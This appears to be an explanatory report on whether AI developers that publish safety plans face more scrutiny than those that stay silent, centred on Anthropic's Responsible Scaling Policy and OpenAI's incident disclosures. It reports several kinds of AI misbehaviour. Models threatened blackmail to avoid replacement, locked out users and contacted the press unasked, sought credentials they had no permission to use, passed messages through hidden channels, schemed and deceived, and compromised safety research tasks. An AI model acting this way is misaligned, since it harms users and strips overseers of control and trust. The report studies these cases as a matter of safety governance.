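# Asymmetric scrutiny of AI developers that publish safety plans and those that do not

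## What AI developers publish about safety, and which of them publish little

Asymmetric scrutiny is the claim that AI developers who publish their safety plans face more criticism, legal exposure or commercial harm than those who do not. It concerns the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of them publish plans for handling severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and then report test results and failures. Others build comparable models and publish little. Scrutiny here means examination by the press, researchers, campaigners, graders, regulators or courts, who can more easily study a company that has released documents. People disagree about how much difference this makes, and about whether a company has any right to complain when outsiders hold it to a public promise.

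In this report, a publisher is a developer that has issued a specific safety plan and reports results against it. A silent developer builds comparable models but has no plan, or has one too vague to check. A disclosure penalty is any disadvantage that a publisher faces but a silent developer with equal conduct does not.

### Frameworks, system cards and incident reports

The plan is usually called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks have an if-then structure: the developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits in advance to certain safeguards if a model has it.

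OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers several areas of risk, including biological and chemical weapons. Its wording on these weapons appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

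Developers have already had to act on clauses like these. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it thought the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first time it had given that rating.

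Outsiders can use a company's published framework to ask whether the company ran the tests it named and whether it held a model back when the results were bad. Vague wording makes these questions harder to answer. For instance, OpenAI itself decides what counts as "sufficiently" minimised. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that readers often could not determine whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54% on the study's criteria, three times the median.

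Published policies also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. With version 3.0, in February 2026, the company stopped making that commitment independent of what competitors do. Readers can see this weakening by comparing the two texts, but they cannot make such a comparison for a company that never published a policy.

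A system card is a developer's report on a particular model, describing its tests, failures and safeguards. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes requiring every large developer to publish one at release and update it after any substantial revision. Readers can compare a system card with the developer's framework to see whether the developer tested for the thresholds it had named, how close the model came, and which safeguards followed. They cannot tell from the card whether the results are right, because the developer ran or commissioned the tests and decided what to redact. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

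Incident reports are the newest and least settled of these documents. They describe something that went wrong with a model in training, testing or use, so they can help show whether safeguards held up outside the tests. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its models had hidden mistakes, sought credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to the public internet. Under a procedure the company also set for itself, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety staff then assign it to a track. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, typically those involving other companies, will take longer. An employee whose request for disclosure is refused can take it to senior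 leadership.

Developers publish all of this voluntarily. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, so each developer decides what counts as an incident and when to mention it. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed dated from the previous October.

Even AI developers that publish safety information do not disclose every incident, and outsiders sometimes reveal one first. Earlier in September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents using a German wiki as their own message board. In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

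### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntarily agreeing to each publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies joined later.

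By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number had more than doubled within the year. Eight of the twenty signatories were not among the twelve. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the documents, lists six of them as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

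Twelve developers have safety frameworks, but a framework can contain very few commitments that outsiders can check. By METR's tally, nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the developer would halt development. Cohere's framework focused largely on more ordinary harms, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

### Who publishes in late 2026

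The table covers the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute compared. It describes the situation as of 3 June 2026, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, except that the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI include later documents.

| Developer | Base | Safety framework | Last update | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes, plus periodic Risk Reports |
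| OpenAI | US | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Yes, under the name "model cards" |
| Meta | US | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | Yes; the framework provides for "preparedness reports" |
| xAI | US | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Yes, with gaps |
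| Mistral | France | None | – | Technical documentation, little on severe risk |
| DeepSeek | China | None | – | Technical reports, little on severe risk |
| Z.ai | China | None | – | Technical reports, little on severe risk |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | None | – | Technical reports, some results on misalignment |

The last column is the least clear-cut, because nearly every developer issues some document with a model and the entries depend on whether that document deals with severe risks. The Institute's reviewers gave all four developers without a framework failing or near-failing marks for risk assessment.

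OpenAI appears to have been more active on safety policy than its entry suggests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI decided its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In May, OpenAI (2026) also introduced a second document to show how its practices line up with California's new transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic keeps a similar compliance document alongside the RSP.

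Mistral and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are exceptions to the table's broad split between American and Chinese developers. xAI has a framework, but the Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to any decision about release, which puts the company close to silent on the definition above. A developer can still be open about some things and closed about others. xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives its Grok chatbot, known as system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not publish theirs. Z.ai has no framework but answered the Institute's survey, which xAI did not.

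Developers that say little publicly about safety may still communicate with the state about it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed domestic safety commitments drawn up by a research institute under China's industry ministry. Chinese rules also require providers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but these rules mainly cover unlawful content and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

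Mistral and Z.ai promised to publish safety plans when they signed the Seoul commitments, but have not yet done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have not published plans either, never signed. All four are still competing in AI development. In October 2026, for example, Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model to date, and described it as competitive with the strongest open models.

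### Three claims, and the comparison each one needs

The complaint that publishers get more scrutiny runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The weakest claim is that developers that publish about safety attract more criticism. Testing it means counting critical articles, reports and campaigns, and adjusting for differences between companies, since a firm with hundreds of millions of users will make more news than a small one whatever it publishes. A higher count would not be surprising. When OpenAI disclosed six incidents in one day, for example, reporters covered them.

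A stronger claim is that observers judge a developer that publishes safety plans more harshly than one that does not, even when their conduct is the same. The volume of criticism hardly matters to this claim. Testing it requires comparing how outsiders reacted to a fact they knew about both companies, such as the same failure on the same test. If they were more lenient toward the company that had promised nothing, the other company has grounds for complaint, though its critics may answer that breaking a promise is itself a difference in conduct.

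Publishing a safety plan can also expose a developer to legal risk. Regulators and plaintiffs can compare the plan with the company's behaviour, and a gap between the two may support an allegation that the company misled people. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have made it unlawful for a developer to lie about compliance with its own framework. Alone, that rule could bind only developers that have a framework, which is one reason to pair it, as Anthropic did, with a duty on every large developer to publish one. Testing whether publication adds legal risk requires checking whether the published document supplied grounds for a case that nobody could otherwise have brought, and whether developers without a published plan face legal risks of their own.

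A developer can receive more criticism than another without being judged more harshly. Suppose that developers A and B each have ten incidents in a year. A publishes eight of them, while B publishes none and outsiders discover one. If every known incident at either company draws five critical articles, A ends the year with forty articles and B with five, an eightfold difference even though each known incident drew the same reaction. If B had instead had sixty incidents and outsiders had still found only one, its total would still be five. The number of articles cannot distinguish a careful silent company from a reckless one, because it depends on how often things went wrong, how often anyone found out, and how people reacted.

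All three claims therefore require comparing a developer that publishes safety plans with a silent one whose conduct is similar, but nobody can check that the conduct is similar. The Future of Life Institute says of its own index that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. Neither a publisher that complains of unfair treatment nor a critic who assumes the worst of its silent rival can show that the rival behaves no better.

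Outside testing can partly make up for this lack of information. All four of the developers without a framework have released models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models without asking permission. Outsiders can therefore examine how the released models behave as well as they can for developers that publish frameworks. Such testing reveals much less about what happens inside the company. Several of the incidents OpenAI described took place during training or involved a model it had not yet released, including one in which models used an internal software store to pass each other requests and answers. For now, only DeepSeek and Mistral are in a position to know whether their models have done the same.

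## The case that publishing brings more criticism than silence

People who think publishers are treated unfairly start from that gap in knowledge. David Manheim offered an analogy in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude 4 You*. If only one car company published a count of the people its cars killed or injured, it would look "monstrously unsafe", though it would also have the clearest incentive to lower the number. As with developers A and B, the company would look worse even if nobody were biased.

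### How publication draws criticism

A written promise gives critics a standard that the company can fail to meet. Anthropic's policy, for instance, once called for new evaluations every three months. *Asks for Anthropic*, a critic's list of requests posted online in 2024, asked the company to clarify when the three-month clock was running. Nobody can ask this of a developer that never named an interval. More exact promises are easier to break, so a company worried about breaking its word is better off promising "appropriate" testing than testing every three months. If so, the developers that publish the most useful documents are also penalized the most.

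A long and candid report is also easy to quote against its publisher, because it will almost certainly contain a sentence that sounds alarming on its own, and often a number to go with it. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the system card that Anthropic issued for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 ran to about 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor. A reporter could find several stories in it without interviewing anyone or running any tests.

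Critics also have limited time, and they tend to focus on the documents that exist. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 review of the first safety frameworks, concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI, though it mentioned five other companies that had described their practices before a British summit. It called Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks net-positive, then listed their faults at length.

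Some critics also direct their demands at developers they think might respond. The 2024 list focuses on Anthropic because its writer thought the company was the most likely to listen. The writer also considered Anthropic the best of the leading developers on safety, and added that a list for any other developer would include most of the same requests plus many more. Ranking developers by the number of public demands they face could therefore easily put Anthropic last, even though this critic thought it was the best.

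### Complaints that need a published text

A common complaint about published plans is that their wording is too vague to bind the company. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorted OpenAI's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. On this reading, the framework requests evaluations for a small minority of AI risks and demands none, and it lets the chief executive deploy models with dangerous capabilities on his own authority. What the text guarantees can differ from what OpenAI does. The company paused work on Astra in 2026, whether or not the text required it to.

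Critics also object that developers evaluate their own models. The Norwegian research institute Simula's 2026 *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because they depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compared with others and about test material that had leaked into training data. They also complained that Anthropic had put bad news under a reassuring headline. For example, Anthropic itself had reported in the card that British government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

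A developer that revises its safety plan risks being accused of weakening it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Nine days before the launch, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered protection against an employee with access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Mowshowitz, who admired most of the launch, thought it looked as though the company could not quite meet its own standard in time. He added that having the document and changing it was still vastly better than not having one.

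*Asks for Anthropic* includes the complaint that the company still had no bug bounty programme, which would reward outsiders for finding faults in its models, more than a year after committing to one. The item was later marked "Done!"

A critic can also accept that a company ran its tests but deny that the results support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) made this argument about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their models often did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and hacking, and the companies usually did not explain why those scores indicated safety.

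Each of these complaints is about something a developer has published, whether a clause, a score, an earlier version, a promise or a set of results. A developer that publishes none of these faces the charge that it has no plan. That charge may be serious, but critics can make it in one sentence and it will be the same next year, whereas a developer that publishes gives them new material with every card or revision.

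Companies that don't publish can face scrutiny too. Mistral and Z.ai have not kept the promise they made at Seoul, and outsiders can test any model they can download. Companies that usually publish are also criticized when they skip a document. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, recalled the criticism of OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, and of Google for issuing a "meager" card weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those lapses probably stood out because readers expected cards from both companies.

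### The system card for Claude Opus 4

The reaction to the Claude Opus 4 card, which Anthropic released with the model on 22 May 2025, illustrates these mechanisms. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

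Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic reported in the card that the model did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

Anthropic gave several reasons not to read that figure as a forecast. The researchers had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Earlier Claude models had also resorted to blackmail, though less often. Anthropic saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary use and concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

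Other passages contained facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Anthropic disclosed that early versions of the model would plan terrorist attacks when prompted, and that it had accidentally omitted a relevant dataset during training. It believed that restoring the dataset, along with other steps, had largely solved the problem. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version, found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed these findings largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions.

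The card also described whistleblowing by the model. If a user appeared to be doing something egregiously wrong, and the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it would frequently take drastic action, such as locking the user out of a system or sending bulk emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic listed this among the "more concerning extremes" of the model's behaviour and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

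The headlines focused on the blackmail. Axios ran *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), and Fortune ran Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025). PC Gamer's headline combined the 84% figure with Apollo's remark that no frontier model it had studied engaged in more strategic deception. The articles were more careful and gave context that anyone who read only the headlines would have missed. Nolan explained that the scenario left the model with two real options, called it "highly contrived", and pointed out that Anthropic, unlike some of its rivals, had launched the model with a full safety report.

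Users and developers were angrier about the whistleblowing. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had written on X that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. In the replies VentureBeat collected, one founder asked in capital letters whether Anthropic had lost its mind, another vowed never to give the model access to his computer, and an engineer wrote that the episode made him root a bit more for OpenAI. Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context and that the behaviour was not possible in normal usage. VentureBeat suggested that the company was turning users away, but people who complain on X may still keep their subscriptions, so the replies don't measure lost sales.

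Five days after the launch, Goldman called the card transparent and asked for more transparency from every developer. She also thought the backlash would probably lead other companies to say less about their own models' bad behaviour. The lapses she cited by OpenAI and Google happened in March and April, so this backlash cannot have caused them, but they show that rivals were already publishing late, or not at all, when Anthropic released its 120-page card.

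### The same test on other companies' models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up in which it tested sixteen models from several developers in scenarios of this kind. The table gives the blackmail rates reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) and by the news site iAfrica. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misread the original prompts, so the researchers left them out of the main results and tested them on an adjusted version.

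| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adjusted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adjusted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adjusted |

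GPT-4.1 is the most telling comparison. OpenAI had released it in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, so reporters had no card from which to draw a headline about blackmail. The 80% figure came from a competitor's test. The same was true of DeepSeek, a silent developer, whose model scored 79%. Neither company necessarily hid anything, since neither may ever have run such a test. The incentive is still worrying, because a developer can avoid this sort of headline by not testing for the behavior.

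Mowshowitz reported that, within days of the launch, people had coaxed whistleblowing similar to Claude's out of o3, o4-mini and Grok-3-mini. He overstated the case in writing that o3 would also resort to blackmail "with far less provocation". In the follow-up, o3 did so in 9% of runs, on a version of the test adjusted to suit it.

These rates are limited as evidence. In passages Nolan quoted, the researchers said that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in showing that Claude was not alone. The researchers stressed how consistent the behaviour was across developers, but a range from 1% to 96% leaves room for real differences between models, even allowing for the change of test. The results show that Claude was not unusual among leading models, but not that every model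 behaves the same way.

They support the first of the three claims set out earlier, that a publisher attracts more criticism than a developer whose model behaves similarly but who has no report to quote. They give weaker support to the claim that observers judge publishers more harshly once the facts are known. When figures for all the companies came out together, Nolan presented them side by side under a headline about leading AI models in general.

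### Whether Anthropic wanted the attention

Anthropic's researchers had hoped for some of this attention. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, made a hostile version of the same point. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that he dismissed AI evaluations as resting on a flawed methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines".

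Anthropic made the experiment memorable on purpose, so it can hardly complain about the headlines, which it accepted in order to get something it wanted. That reasoning does not apply to the whole card, however. Anthropic also disclosed a missing dataset and a contractor's advice against deployment, neither of which makes good campaign material. The researcher wanted policymakers to worry about AI in general, but Anthropic also faced some distrust of Claude from customers.

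Many of the angriest users thought Anthropic had built Claude to inform on them, and were objecting to that rather than to the disclosure. VentureBeat first described the whistleblowing as a "feature", then corrected the article because nobody had designed it as one. BGR likewise traced the anger to Bowman's post, which had left out the unusual instructions needed to trigger the behaviour. If Anthropic had deliberately made a model that reports its customers, critics could fairly have condemned Anthropic but not a company whose model did so by accident.

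The anger therefore rested largely on a misunderstanding of Anthropic's intentions. It still counts as a disclosure penalty as defined here, because a developer whose model behaved the same way but whose staff kept quiet would not have faced it. A more careful post might have prevented much of the trouble over whistleblowing, but it is hard to think of wording that would have kept an 84% blackmail rate from attracting attention.

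### Safety research that stays unpublished

Fear of criticism may keep some findings from being published. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post that its writer describes as speculative in places, gathers accounts from current and former staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It includes the argument that a paper about an unsolved problem makes the company look bad, and so gets through internal review less easily than a paper that offers a solution.

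The testimony about OpenAI is mixed. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher at the company described a growing number of hurdles and said it was much harder to publish about a problem without a solution. Leo Gao, who worked there at the time, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

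Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. It had also introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A senior member of Anthropic's technical staff said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything.

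Avoiding bad press is only one possible motive, and the post's writer thinks more mundane ones probably explain most of the unpublished work. Papers take time to write, and some results would help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. Legal risk may also matter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, with a score of only 32% for risk disclosure. It suggests a commercial reason, which is that good capability results help sell a product, while admitting risk could invite lawsuits.

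Private disclosure may not remove the problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers whether companies should share detailed findings with government bodies, and warns that they might still censor themselves if the recipients are close to a regulator.

Employees can also decide that speaking in public is not worth the trouble. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, answered the 2024 list of requests by describing how hard it is to comment online about his employer. He has to avoid revealing confidential information, he runs drafts past several colleagues, and if he misremembers something, people treat him as a liar. He guessed that most of his colleagues stay out of such discussions because they are exhausting, and said that a loud minority made the AI safety community the most hostile environment he spends time in. Another commenter in the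 *Asks for Anthropic* thread argued instead that writing in public was stressful mostly because Anthropic's plan was so hard to defend. If that is right, the difficulties he described came mostly from the plan, and Anthropic would not deserve to escape them by saying less.

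## The case for holding developers to what they published

Other people think that developers that publish safety plans have earned the extra scrutiny. When a company promises to stop if its models become too dangerous, researchers who worry about AI are more willing to work there, and officials are more willing to trust it. Those people have acted on the promise, so the company owes them something that a rival that made no promise does not. Similarly, a restaurant that advertises a nut-free kitchen deserves more blame for a stray peanut than one that made no such claim, because people with allergies relied on the advertisement when they chose it.

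Anthropic used its promise to win influence with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for policies like its own, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. When it announced version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and said the principles behind these frameworks had helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

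In 2023 no regulator enforced these frameworks, so the pressure to honour them had to come from elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led the drafting of version 3 at Anthropic, describes the original thinking in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had set for itself. If the promise was supposed to work this way, outsiders have to be willing to embarrass a company that falls short, because otherwise the promise is only advertising.

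### Anthropic's earlier promises to pause

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. It committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It expected its near-term commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

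Anthropic wrote in the same document that it would update the policy periodically, both to define the higher safety levels and to make "course corrections" to existing levels and safeguards as it learned more. Version 2 also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards reached a dangerous threshold.

The hardest requirements did not yet apply. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development would need security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing its weights. Anthropic wrote that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

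### What version 3 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

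| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safety measures |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic plans exploratory projects |
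| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Reporting on overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| External review | Input from outside experts | Full public review, under narrow conditions |

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets fairly concrete goals. For example, the company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also wants its own testers to get better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but missing a goal will not oblige it to stop anything.

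Risk Reports go further than system cards. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they have to explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. If the explanation depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the board) must approve the report.

Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether each condition is met. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and sees a nearly complete copy of the report. Karnofsky defends waiting until this point to require review by arguing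 that this kind of review is untried and that few qualified organisations are free of ties to Anthropic's staff. The company was already running pilots when it released version 3.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, compared Anthropic's old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place but had weakened its promise about future ones. It had also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. They first reacted negatively, largely because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to think that admitting real constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

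### The charge that Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the most detailed accusation in comments on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He had been pressing them about an earlier assurance, which many of them disputed, that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities. In almost every conversation, he said, they answered that the RSP was different, that it was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to its thresholds.

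Habryka also said that employees had told him they were aiming to keep out state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. He replied that this level of security was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, they dismissed him as knowing too little about security. He called the switch to version 3 "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

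One of these exchanges was public. A critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the relevant sentence in bold, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After version 3 came out, Hubinger said he had only been explaining the policy's conditions and had never claimed that they would not change. Habryka compared this to a website owner who tells a worried user that the privacy policy plainly forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

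Hubinger's reading of his own words is possible, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, so a reader would naturally have taken his answer as reassurance about what the company would do.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it. He still thought the company "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He wrote that there would now be "no commitments, only statements of intent", and asked Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "committed". He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time despite real harm to itself.

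Neither man wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. But he faulted Anthropic for publishing it in the first place, and he thought people who break promises should answer for it even when breaking them is the best remaining choice.

Mowshowitz also reproduced a list by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, of the benefits Anthropic had allegedly gained from the promise. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspected, but could not confirm, that the promise had also helped raise money from safety-minded investors.

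Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the voluntary promises were meant to show that such rules could work and so make legislation more likely. He would not comment on fundraising. But he wrote that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be.

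Habryka thought the damage went well beyond Anthropic. Around 2023, people worried about AI were choosing between asking governments to slow development directly and asking companies for conditional promises. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into the promises and the tests needed to trigger them. Karnofsky disagreed, pointing out that work on testing had begun earlier and had other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither strategy. He also saw almost no political support for an immediate slowdown, so he doubted asking governments to slow development would have achieved more.

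### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky first replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He had expected a new kind of risk management to change dramatically. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

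Karnofsky argues that the old promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, because nobody knew how to build the necessary safeguards in time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wished it did not face that pressure.

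Uncertain test results make this worse. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out biological risk. Nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had supported a large laboratory trial. When the evidence is this unclear, an assessor can reach the convenient conclusion without saying anything false. Karnofsky doubted that a pause would alarm anyone if Anthropic could not show that the danger was real.

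His experience with ASL-3 persuaded him that promises work best when the target is ambitious but achievable. The policy had pushed many teams to cooperate on stopping people from getting weapons advice from Claude, and he believed Anthropic would not otherwise have done as well. The higher levels did not have this effect. Staff could either gamble on drastic projects or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

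A commenter using the name aysja drew the opposite lesson. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate its risks, people should doubt that the company can govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky answered that he had been describing ordinary psychological pressure, not suggesting that executives had pressured anyone. That answers a charge of misconduct, but psychological pressure can also make an assessment unreliable.

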